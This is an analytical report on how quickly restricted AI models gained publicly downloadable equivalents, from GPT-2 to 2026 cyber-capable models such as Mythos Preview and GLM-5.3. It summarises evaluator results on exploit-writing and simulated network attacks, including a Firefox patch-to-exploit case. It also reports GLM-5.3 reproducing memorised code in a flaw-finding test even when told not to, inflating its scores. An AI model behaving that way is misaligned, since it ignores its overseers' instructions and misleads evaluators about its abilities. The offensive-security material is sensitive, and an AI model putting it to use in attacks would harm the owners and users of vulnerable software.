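OPT-175B only just passed Cottier's test, with accuracy about 2 percent lower than GPT-3's on average across 14 benchmarks. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks when the models were given only an instruction, but tended to lag when they also saw worked examples. It was much better at recognising hate speech. Zhang and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's service might be adding safety controls that the original GPT-3 lacked. If so, the hate speech result partly reflects those controls, not just a difference between the models.

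Meta gave the OPT-175B weights only to researchers who applied for them, so the model was not a public copy of GPT-3 in the ordinary sense. Anyone could download BLOOM, which the BigScience research collaboration released in July 2022, 25 months after GPT-3. BLOOM was similar to GPT-3 in size and design but was not a replica. As late as 15 November 2022, Cottier was 90 percent confident that no publicly downloadable model was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. By that stricter standard, the lag was at least 29 months.

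| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Computing cost including experiments and failures | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The GPT-3 cost estimates are rough, and Cottier's 90 percent range for the $49 million figure is $15 million to $130 million, but the drop in cost is too large for that uncertainty to explain. Meta's chips were up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's, and by 2022 developers could download good software for training models across hundreds of chips.

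Computing was the main obstacle for others. Cottier estimated that a typical project of this kind spent about 16 times as much on computing as on salaries. Expertise was the second-largest obstacle. The volunteer group EleutherAI tried to replicate GPT-3 but only reached a model with 20 billion parameters. Cottier was 85 percent confident that nobody had publicly built a GPT-3-like model without the involvement of an AI company with more than $10 million. Data and ideas were smaller obstacles, partly because OpenAI had published the design of GPT-3 in detail.

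Google and DeepMind already had the money, chips and engineers to build a model like GPT-3, but Cottier thinks they had not realised how useful it would be or how predictably it would improve with size. GPT-3's success convinced them, and publicity about the model sped up the spread of similar models more than any other factor in the study. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had published nothing, it would have taken about six more months (range one to 18) for anyone else to discover a model of GPT-3's ability or the scaling trends behind it. Announcing a restricted ability therefore shows well-equipped rivals that it is worth building, even if the developer releases no code.

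Cottier calls much of this data highly uncertain, and it comes from a few cases in one field. The order of the obstacles is better supported than any of the dollar figures. The comparison with GPT-2 also fits, since the Brown students needed $50,000 and the lag was six months, whereas Meta needed about $6 million and the lag was nearly four times as long.

### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights to researchers who applied, as it had with OPT-175B. The weights "leaked almost immediately" (Matuschak, *LLaMa*), when an anonymous user posted a download link on the message board 4chan about a week after the announcement.

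The leaked copy of LLaMA was the same file as the restricted one, so it passes the parity test automatically. The leak also settled whether the public had a model as good as GPT-3, which BLOOM had left in doubt. In Meta's own tests, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the parameters. For anyone who doubted that BLOOM equaled GPT-3, the first public equivalent arrived with the leak, 33 months after GPT-3.

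Cottier's study, finished a few months earlier, had left out leaks because they did not seem to have mattered so far. The weights of one image generator, Stable Diffusion, had already leaked in August 2022, 12 days after Stability AI first offered the model through a hosted service, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Stability AI was about to publish the weights anyway, so that leak changed little.

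Restricted weights do not always leak so quickly. OpenAI's partners had the full GPT-2 for months with no known leak. Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of researchers could obtain OPT-175B, and as of late 2022 he knew of no leak. The number of recipients probably matters, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since Meta used a similar application process for OPT-175B and LLaMA. Demand may explain the rest. OPT-175B needed a rack of expensive chips and performed slightly worse than a service already on sale. The smaller LLaMA models fitted on one graphics card, and within two weeks of the announcement a programmer had written software to run them on a laptop.

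Meta sent takedown notices to some sites that helped people get the original LLaMA weights, but copies continued to circulate. In July 2023 it published the weights of the next generation, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use, including most businesses.

### GPT-4 and Llama 3.1

GPT-4 went on sale on 14 March 2023, and Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024. An Epoch AI analysis led by Cottier, which TIME reported on in November 2024, put the lag between the two at about 16 months. Epoch compared models' scores on standard tests and the computing used to train them, and found that the best open models were generally about a year behind the best closed ones.

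Judging by its scores, Llama had almost certainly caught up with the first GPT-4. In Matuschak's comparison, Llama 3.1 405B was about 2 percentage points ahead on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, and 22 points ahead on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Even the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 beat the original GPT-4 on HumanEval, so open models had probably passed GPT-4 on that test some time before July 2024. The 16-month lag therefore applies to general ability and is too long for short programming problems.

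The lag was similar on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that a model must solve by writing code. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, Llama's 405-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4's ability on these tasks more than a year later. The lag is about 13 months, counting from the June 2023 version of GPT-4 used in the comparison.

The starting date affects the measured lag more than the choice of test does. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. OpenAI therefore had the model from about August 2022, and counting from then, the lag was nearly two years.

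OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, before Llama 3.1 appeared. Cloutier and colleagues averaged four benchmarks of the period, scaling each so that the best result was 100. GPT-4o scored 95.5 and Llama 3.1 405B scored 86. The first open-weight model to roughly match GPT-4o was DeepSeek V3, which scored 94.1 and came out in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o. The lag was shorter than GPT-4's partly because, by their account, OpenAI designed GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster rather than much more capable.

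Meta chose to publish Llama and could afford to because selling access to AI models "isn't our business model", as its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2024. Few individuals could run the model at home because its 405 billion parameters take up about 810 gigabytes, so most people used it through companies that hosted it. These companies could monitor their customers much as OpenAI did, but a customer who disliked one host's rules could move to another.

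### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI began selling o1-preview, the first well-known reasoning model. Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them largely by rewarding attempts that end in a correct answer. OpenAI hid o1-preview's raw steps from users, partly for competitive reasons.

Full o1 at first seemed far ahead of downloadable models. According to Epoch AI, it beat the best of them, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of postgraduate science questions, and by 29 on the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1. On several benchmarks, R1 reached scores that o1-preview had been the first model to reach, 130 days earlier.

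By other reasonable tests, the lag was much shorter or twice as long. It was 46 days if measured from the full o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 was about level with that model on competition mathematics. Cloutier and colleagues averaged a group of harder tests and found R1 12.1 points short of OpenAI's model. An updated version, R1-0528, closed that gap in May 2025, so by their test the lag was 8.5 months. They also write that "no one actually used R1" for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but companies did not switch to R1 as its scores might have suggested they would.

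DeepSeek trained R1 itself and published a description of the method. Within days OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, meaning that it had trained on their outputs. DeepSeek later denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI. Outsiders cannot settle the matter, but when a company sells access to a closed model, competitors can potentially train on any answer it gives. This risk gave OpenAI one reason to hide o1's reasoning.

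### Training, leaks and deliberate release

The table gives the copy most often cited for each model.

| Original | Who could already use it | Copy outside the developer's control | Lag | Parity test | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | Chosen partners | OpenGPT-2, August 2019 | About 6 months | Similar perplexity | Students trained their own |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Approved customers, then anyone | OPT-175B, May 2022, for approved researchers | 23 months | Within about 2 percent on 14 benchmarks | A rival trained its own |
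| LLaMA (February 2023) | Approved researchers | The same weights, March 2023 | About a week | Identical file | Leak |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Paying customers | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months | Equal or better on standard tests | A rival's deliberate release |
| o1-preview (September 2024) | Paying customers | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 months | Same scores on several benchmarks | A rival's deliberate release |

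Only the LLaMA row measures how long a developer's restriction on its own files lasted. The weights of GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 are not known to have leaked, so the lag for those models depended on when other companies built an equivalent model and then chose to publish it. The choice to publish could take longer than building the model. Cottier found nine GPT-3-like models built before OPT-175B, and none had widely available weights. For much of the 23-month lag, several companies could therefore build such a model while the public had no copy.

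The fall from 23 months to 16 and then to 4.3 is weak evidence of a trend, because each figure comes from one pair of models and a different parity test. Since 2025, researchers have relied more on indexes that average many tests.

One practical effect of losing control was that generating text became cheaper. In 2022 Cottier estimated that generating 150 million English words cost about $4,000 through OpenAI's service and $240 on rented machines running BLOOM. The cheaper route required a strong computer science graduate and perhaps three months of preparation, so it made sense only for someone who needed a lot of text. A large disinformation campaign would need that much, and it would also have the most reason to avoid a company that reads its requests.

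Meta had as much trouble as Stability AI enforcing its rules on downloaded copies. Its terms prohibited military use, but in the autumn of 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese research institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military tool on an old version of Llama. Days later, on 4 November, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to American national security agencies and their contractors.

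## Models that can write software exploits, 2026

From 2019 to 2025, developers worried mainly about the text their language models could produce. By 2026 the leading models could also write working exploits, work that governments had long paid spyware companies and defence contractors to do. Anthropic and OpenAI reserved their strongest hacking models for organisations they had vetted. Between June and August, two Chinese companies published the weights of three models, each closer to the restricted ones than the last.

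### Mythos Preview and its vetted users

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it gave selected partners access through its Project Glasswing programme. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a general-purpose model that did well at everything and exceptionally well at computer security.

A single flaw usually gives an attacker only a limited power, such as reading a small part of a program's memory, and a full attack combines several such powers. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview could obtain these powers and combine them, and that this concerned Anthropic most in its internal tests. Epoch AI later merged about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-building, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview's April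 result was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend.

OpenAI had a comparable model within weeks. On AISI's hardest hacking tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 percent of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, according to Digital Today. AISI also tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines that nobody is defending. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts.

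In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that it also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed that simulation before. The name "Mythos Preview" therefore covers at least two versions of different strength, so a public copy could match the April version and still be weaker than the one AISI tested in May.

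Ordinary customers could buy GPT-5.5 with safeguards. The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had those safeguards switched off for its measurements. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent on ExploitBench, a test of exploit-writing, and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 percent. On a set of hard hacking puzzles, Mythos Preview scored 65.6 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 70.5 percent. GPT-5.5 was about as capable at hacking overall, but weaker at the skill that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

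OpenAI also had a model for vetted customers, GPT-5.5-Cyber. By 23 June the company had made it more permissive and more capable, and it was beating Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The same article reports that Aisle, a security firm, claims its own AI system outperformed Mythos in several tests. Aisle sells that system, so its claim needs outside confirmation. Anthropic and OpenAI both require organisations to register before using their best models for security exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

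### The June access order and GLM-5.2

In June a US order suspended foreign access to Anthropic models. Days later, on 16 June, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. The order could stop foreign companies from using Anthropic's service, but not from downloading GLM-5.2 and running it themselves. How much they lost by switching depended on how good GLM-5.2 was compared with Anthropic's models.

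Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, two of Anthropic's generally available models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described the model as a rival to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in agentic work, at roughly half the running cost. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers, and found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software-writing test. CAISI had built the test itself and not published it, so a developer could not have trained a model on the answers, even by accident.

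Most 2026 assessments include ExploitBench, a benchmark developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. It can earn up to 16 points per flaw, starting with reaching the faulty code and ending with the ability to run any code the attacker chooses. A high score shows that a model can exploit flaws somebody else has found, but the benchmark doesn't test whether it can find new ones.

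GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent, against 38.1 for Opus 4.8 and 57.2 for Mythos Preview. CAISI then combined this score with results from other cyber tests using item response theory, which estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, so it can compare models that took different tests. Its scale works like the Elo ratings of video generators, with 400 extra points multiplying a model's odds of solving a task by ten. On this scale, GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, so the gap was about four months.

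AISI reached the same conclusion in July with different tests. It used 70 short tasks. A technically minded beginner could solve the easiest 18, while the hardest 8 require a decade or more of experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at every level of difficulty.

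On The Last Ones, with ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. This result explains the upper end of AISI's range of four to seven months. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or failed to keep track of a long plan. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few.

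AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had put the gap at 6 to 10 months. The narrowing is probably real, but the two ranges overlap and each comes from a handful of models. The newer range also understates the gap for DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open-weight model in the July study. On The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a frontier model for hacking even when new, so V4-Pro's gap on long attacks was more than seven months.

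Two other measurements from the same period agree fairly well with these. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security research company Irregular, puts the model in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but finds it less reliable. GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of a long attack but never finished one. Lyptus Research, whose study The Decoder describes, measured how long hacking tasks take human experts and tested which ones each model could do. Across 291 tasks, open models trailed the best models by about 5.7 months. The length of task the best models could do was also doubling every 5.7 months, so open models could handle tasks about half as long.

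In late June, the best model anyone could download had well under half of Mythos Preview's score on ExploitBench and could not finish an attack on an undefended network. On those measurements, it was premature to think, as some observers did, that the argument about restriction was over. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had just warned that AI was speeding up cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could confine these abilities to well-meaning users.

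### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came closer. Moonshot put it on sale on 16 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week later and before the weights came out, gives it 32 percent on ExploitBench, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent earlier that month, so differences of two or three points between tests mean little.

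Kimi K3 never reached the top level of ExploitBench, where the attacker can run any code. The most capable closed models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and no safeguard stopped it. Moonshot released the model's weights on 27 July.

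Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts is weak evidence that it matched the newer Mythos Preview, which succeeded in six of ten. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6 percent of the time. The averages also favor Mythos Preview, so Kimi K3 was almost certainly weaker. From 27 July, anyone with enough chips could run a model that sometimes takes over a small, undefended network without help.

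### GLM-5.3

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained by having it practise on cyber tasks. Z.ai said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would withhold the weights for two weeks of safety work. Axios reported that only selected security partners could use the model during that time, in controlled environments. Z.ai then published all 320 billion parameters under a licence that permits almost any use, while Anthropic and OpenAI kept their registration requirements in place.

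By Z.ai's own account, its GLM-5.3 model could find software flaws as well as Mythos 5, Anthropic's vetted-access model of the summer, but could not exploit them as well. Mythos 5 is Claude Fable 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards removed. Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen give the main scores Z.ai published. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can read code, spot a flaw and confirm that it is real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 and Mythos 5 scored 78.0. In a timed test of writing attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247.

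Mythos 5 is a stricter comparison than Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic announced in April. Outside evaluators published five assessments of GLM-5.3 between mid-September and the end of October, and they disagreed on how far behind it was.

CAISI published first, on 17 September. It called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work to date and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared in April, four months before GLM-5.3's release.

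In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 12 percent of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14 percent. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published on 29 September, reports the comparison and concludes that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". It adds that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards. Distinguishing a 12 percent success rate from a 14 percent one takes about 4,400 attempts with each model, so with fewer the two can't reliably be told apart. Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it had justified restricting Mythos Preview by expecting such models to spread. But it also competes with Z.ai, and few companies would call a free rival nearly equal to their own restricted product without evidence.

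Epoch AI's estimate of 16 October, a gap of six to seven months on its cyber index, was less flattering to GLM-5.3.

Irregular also built 13 scenarios from real incidents, which were harder than single exploits. The model had to choose a route into a simulated network, carry out interdependent steps, and recover from failed approaches. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the scenarios and completed three of them at least once, while GLM-5.2 had completed none. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. OpenAI's much newer GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar but not identical set. "At least once" is a generous standard because it counts one lucky success the same as success on every try.

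The last of the five came from Japan's AI Safety Institute on 30 October. Four weeks earlier, the institute had reported that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread only a limited extent to open-weight models. That report was based on a test of GLM-5.2, though GLM-5.3 had been public for more than a month. When the institute repeated the test with GLM-5.3, the model scored 8.34 out of 16 on ExploitBench, compared with 5.22 for Opus 4.8, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.3 reached the top level on eight of the 41 flaws and Opus 4.8 on one. The 41 tasks cost about $680 and took 74 hours of running time.

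### Why the evaluators disagree

| Evaluator | What it tested | Closed models that GLM-5.3 resembles | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (September) | Share of attempts that produce a working exploit | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| CAISI (September) | Cyber benchmarks | Leading American systems of about April 2026 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI (October) | Index of about fifteen benchmarks | The closed frontier of January or February 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
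| Irregular (October) | Long attacks on simulated networks | A progression that began with GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Up to about 8 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from the tasks. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber exercises, and the model improved most on those with a clear target, such as building an exploit for a given flaw. ExploitBench is such a test, and several evaluators used it, so their scores can be compared. Each figure below is a percentage of the available points.

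| Model | ExploitBench score | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open weights, June) | 21 to 24 | CAISI, AISI, Japan's institute |
| Kimi K3 (open weights, July) | 32 | AISI and CAISI |
| Opus 4.8 (closed, public) | 33 to 38 | Japan's institute, CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 (closed, public) | 41 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 (open weights, August) | 52 to 61 | Japan's institute, Z.ai, CAISI |
| Mythos Preview (restricted, April) | 57 | CAISI |
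| Mythos 5 (restricted) | 78 | Z.ai |

On this test GLM-5.3 is level with Mythos Preview and well ahead of GPT-5.5. The top of its range should be adjusted downward, because CAISI gave GLM-5.3 three tries at each flaw and counted the best one, while Japan's institute gave it only one. On Irregular's long attacks, where the model has to keep a plan going across several machines, GLM-5.3 looks like a model from an earlier stage. The public therefore seems to have caught up in tools for breaking into a browser, but not in tools for taking over a company.

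Tasks can't be the whole explanation, since most of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's index also test exploit-building. Closed models improved unusually sharply in April, so a small difference in scores can change the estimated lag by months. Suppose the best closed model scored 40 from February and 60 from April, and an open-weight model scores 58 in August. An evaluator who treats 58 and 60 as equal will put the open model four months behind. One who requires it to fully match a closed model's score will compare it with February's model and put it six months behind. A difference as small as Anthropic's 12 against 14 percent could have the same effect.

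Epoch AI's figure also depends on the date a reader counts back from. In the organisation's newsletter of 23 October, *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe GLM-5.3 as about equal to the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". Researchers usually measure such gaps between release dates, so this more likely means January or February, counting back from GLM-5.3's release. Taken literally, the phrase counts back from the newsletter's date to late March or April, which could include Mythos Preview.

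Setting up an unfamiliar model wrongly can cause larger errors than any of these. On its first run, Japan's institute gave Z.ai's new model, GLM-5.3, a score of 0.61 out of 16, worse than GLM-5.2. According to the logs, the model had never submitted its work to the marking program in 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings that controlled how the model received and reused its earlier reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34. It could not say which setting had mattered most. Because of setup mistakes like these, most tests of open-weight models probably underestimate them a little, as AISI says of its own tests.

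Memorised code, by contrast, can inflate scores. In a separate test, Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model had evidently seen the original code during training, and text it reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. It kept reproducing memorised code even when Irregular forbade it. Closed models also rely on memory in such tests, so the comparison between models may still hold, but the absolute scores overstate how well any of them would find a flaw in code it has never seen. ExploitBench has the same weakness, since its flaws are public and explanations of some of them may have been in the training data.

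None of these tests reproduces an attack on a well-defended target. ExploitBench runs V8 by itself, without the barriers that a real browser puts between a web page and the rest of the computer. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. These simplifications limit what the scores imply about real harm, but they do not much affect the lag between restricted and public models, because both faced the same targets.

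### How long the lag was

If GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview, the lag ended when Z.ai published the weights, two weeks after it announced the model on 14 August. That puts the end of the lag at 28 August, 143 days (4.7 months) after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The 129 days between the two announcements understate the lag, because Z.ai limited GLM-5.3 to selected partners until it published the weights. Other parity tests give different lags.

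| Parity test | Public copy | Lag from 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's hardest hacking tasks, if a service with safeguards counts | GPT-5.5 | A few weeks |
| Completing The Last Ones at least once | Kimi K3's weights, 27 July | 111 days (3.6 months) |
| Writing exploits for known flaws | GLM-5.3's weights, about 28 August | 143 days (4.7 months) |
| Epoch AI's cyber index, counted back from August | None by 16 October | More than 192 days (6.3 months) |

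The third row best fits the reason for the restriction. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because of its ability to write exploits, and GLM-5.3 came close to it on that ability in both Anthropic's own tests and CAISI's numbers. Counting from Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview would add weeks or months.

The figure also applies only to the April model. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Anthropic's vetted customers had Mythos 5, which scored 24 points higher on ExploitBench, so public models had not yet matched Mythos 5. Vetted users stayed ahead throughout, although each model they started with had a public equivalent or near-equivalent within months.

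Neither restriction nor the June order seems to have slowed Z.ai much. Its models' ExploitBench scores more than doubled in the ten weeks between the two sets of weights. Part of that gain may come from distillation, but the targeted training Z.ai described could account for much of it.

### What defenders did with the time

Fasano and colleagues credit Anthropic's partners in Glasswing with finding more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. It is much less clear how many were fixed in time. By 22 May, open-source maintainers had patched only 14 percent of the roughly 530 serious flaws on Anthropic's list.

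At that pace the maintainers would have patched about 240 by 28 August, fewer than half of the flaws Anthropic had already reported in May. The real number may well be higher, because many reports were probably recent in May and repairs take time. The 14 percent figure also may not apply to all 10,000 flaws, because that total probably includes some that large companies found in their own products, and a company with a paid security team can repair its code faster than volunteers can.

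According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. The flaws were in system kernels (the core of an operating system), browser engines and network software, and some were about 40 years old. The list comes from Z.ai, and some entries may duplicate flaws that Glasswing's partners had already found. But if even a fraction were new, dozens of well-funded organisations had searched for four months and still left many flaws for the next model to find.

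Firefox is open-source, so anyone can see Mozilla's fixes before the updated browser reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), the Epoch AI team used GLM-5.3 to work backwards from published fixes to the flaws they repaired. With $1,000 of computing, the model built a working attack that could read files and steal saved passwords when a Firefox user opened a web page. The approach worked against six recent releases. In 2017, WannaCry exploited the delay between a patch's release and its installation. The Firefox attack instead relied on the days or weeks before Mozilla shipped the update, when users had no patch to install.

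Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to bring people to the malicious page, and that several such steps must succeed before anyone is harmed. In late October, a run of disclosures of critical flaws, including some in the software-development platform GitLab, became known as "Black October", and incident responders were reportedly stretched. Lambert's best guess is that much of this came from defenders putting more people and money into finding and patching flaws. If so, the work that Glasswing was meant to finish before a public copy arrived was speeding up two months after one did.

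## The average gap between closed and open-weight models

Evaluators put GLM-5.3 between four and eight months behind closed models at hacking. Estimates since late 2025 that average over many skills mostly put open-weight models three to six months behind. The gap is nearly twice as long on tests whose questions developers cannot see beforehand.

### Putting many tests on one scale

A single benchmark is useful for only a short time. Nearly every model fails it when it is new, and a year or two later the best models answer almost everything correctly. In both cases, the scores don't show which models are better. Many pairs of models have also never been tested on the same benchmark.

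The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around both problems with a method much like item response theory, which CAISI used to combine its cyber tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the statistical model behind it. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope α is small for a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks, because scores on it rise gradually, and large for one whose tasks are all about equally hard.

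Suppose model X scores 50 percent on benchmark P, model Y scores 50 percent on benchmark Q, and neither has been tested on the other's benchmark. A third model scores 73 percent on P and 27 percent on Q. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, the third model's capability is one unit above P's difficulty and one unit below Q's. Q is therefore two units harder than P, and Y is two units more capable than X.

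Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and found the values that best fit those scores. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 for the published index, which leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark results.

One number cannot describe a model completely. Anthropic's models did better on a coding benchmark than the fit predicted, and Google's did better on one that involved images. But the ranking does not depend much on which tests Epoch AI chose. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95, across 118 model versions, between ECI and a measure built from different benchmarks. The two measures can still differ on a particular model by a few points, which is as large as the gap between the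 best closed and open-weight models.

### Reading the gap from the scores

Researchers plot the best closed score and the best open-weight score to date as two stepped lines over time. The backward-looking gap on a given day is the horizontal distance from the open-weight line back to the closed line at the same score, or how long ago a closed model first reached that score.

Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Among closed models, GPT-5 had scored slightly lower, at 150.0, in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 therefore came 153 days, or about five months, after a closed model first passed its score.

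Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The gap in score between the lines grew from about 6 points to 8, but the gap in time grew by only the three days that had passed. Although a better closed model raises the score that open-weight models still have to reach, it never changes the backward-looking gap, because the level they have already reached stays the same.

These scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3. To account for this, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If Kimi K2.6 was level with GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2, December) under this rule but not with Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3, 5 February), its gap at release would be 74 days instead of 153.

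Epoch AI measured the gap this way for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and got an average of four months. If the open-weight model must score higher than the closed one, the average is six months. The vertical gap averaged 8 points, and Epoch AI estimates that the closed frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress, which is closer to the six-month average than to the four-month one. The four-month figure is close to the shortest gap that the scores allow.

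### The estimates since 2024

In November 2024, TIME reported Epoch AI's finding that open models were about a year behind closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average gap at 3.5 months, which it rounded to three. Most of this apparent fall comes from the change of method, because the later average covers January 2023 to October 2025, which includes the period used for the earlier estimate.

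Meta's Llama 3.1 405B shows how both figures can be right. It caught up with GPT-4 after 16 months. But the closed frontier had risen only about four points on Epoch AI's index (ECI) in that time, and Llama was level on that index with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of the day. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, puts Llama 71 days behind. The same release closed the old gap with GPT-4 and most of the gap with newer models, so an average of catch-up times for famous models will be much longer than an average of the gap on each day.

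Raschka's newest readings are from 3 December 2026, when the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the Anthropic model whose score it matched. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since. The gap is always smallest on the day a new best open-weight model is released, so a release-day figure is smaller than a daily average. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it was released on 1 December.

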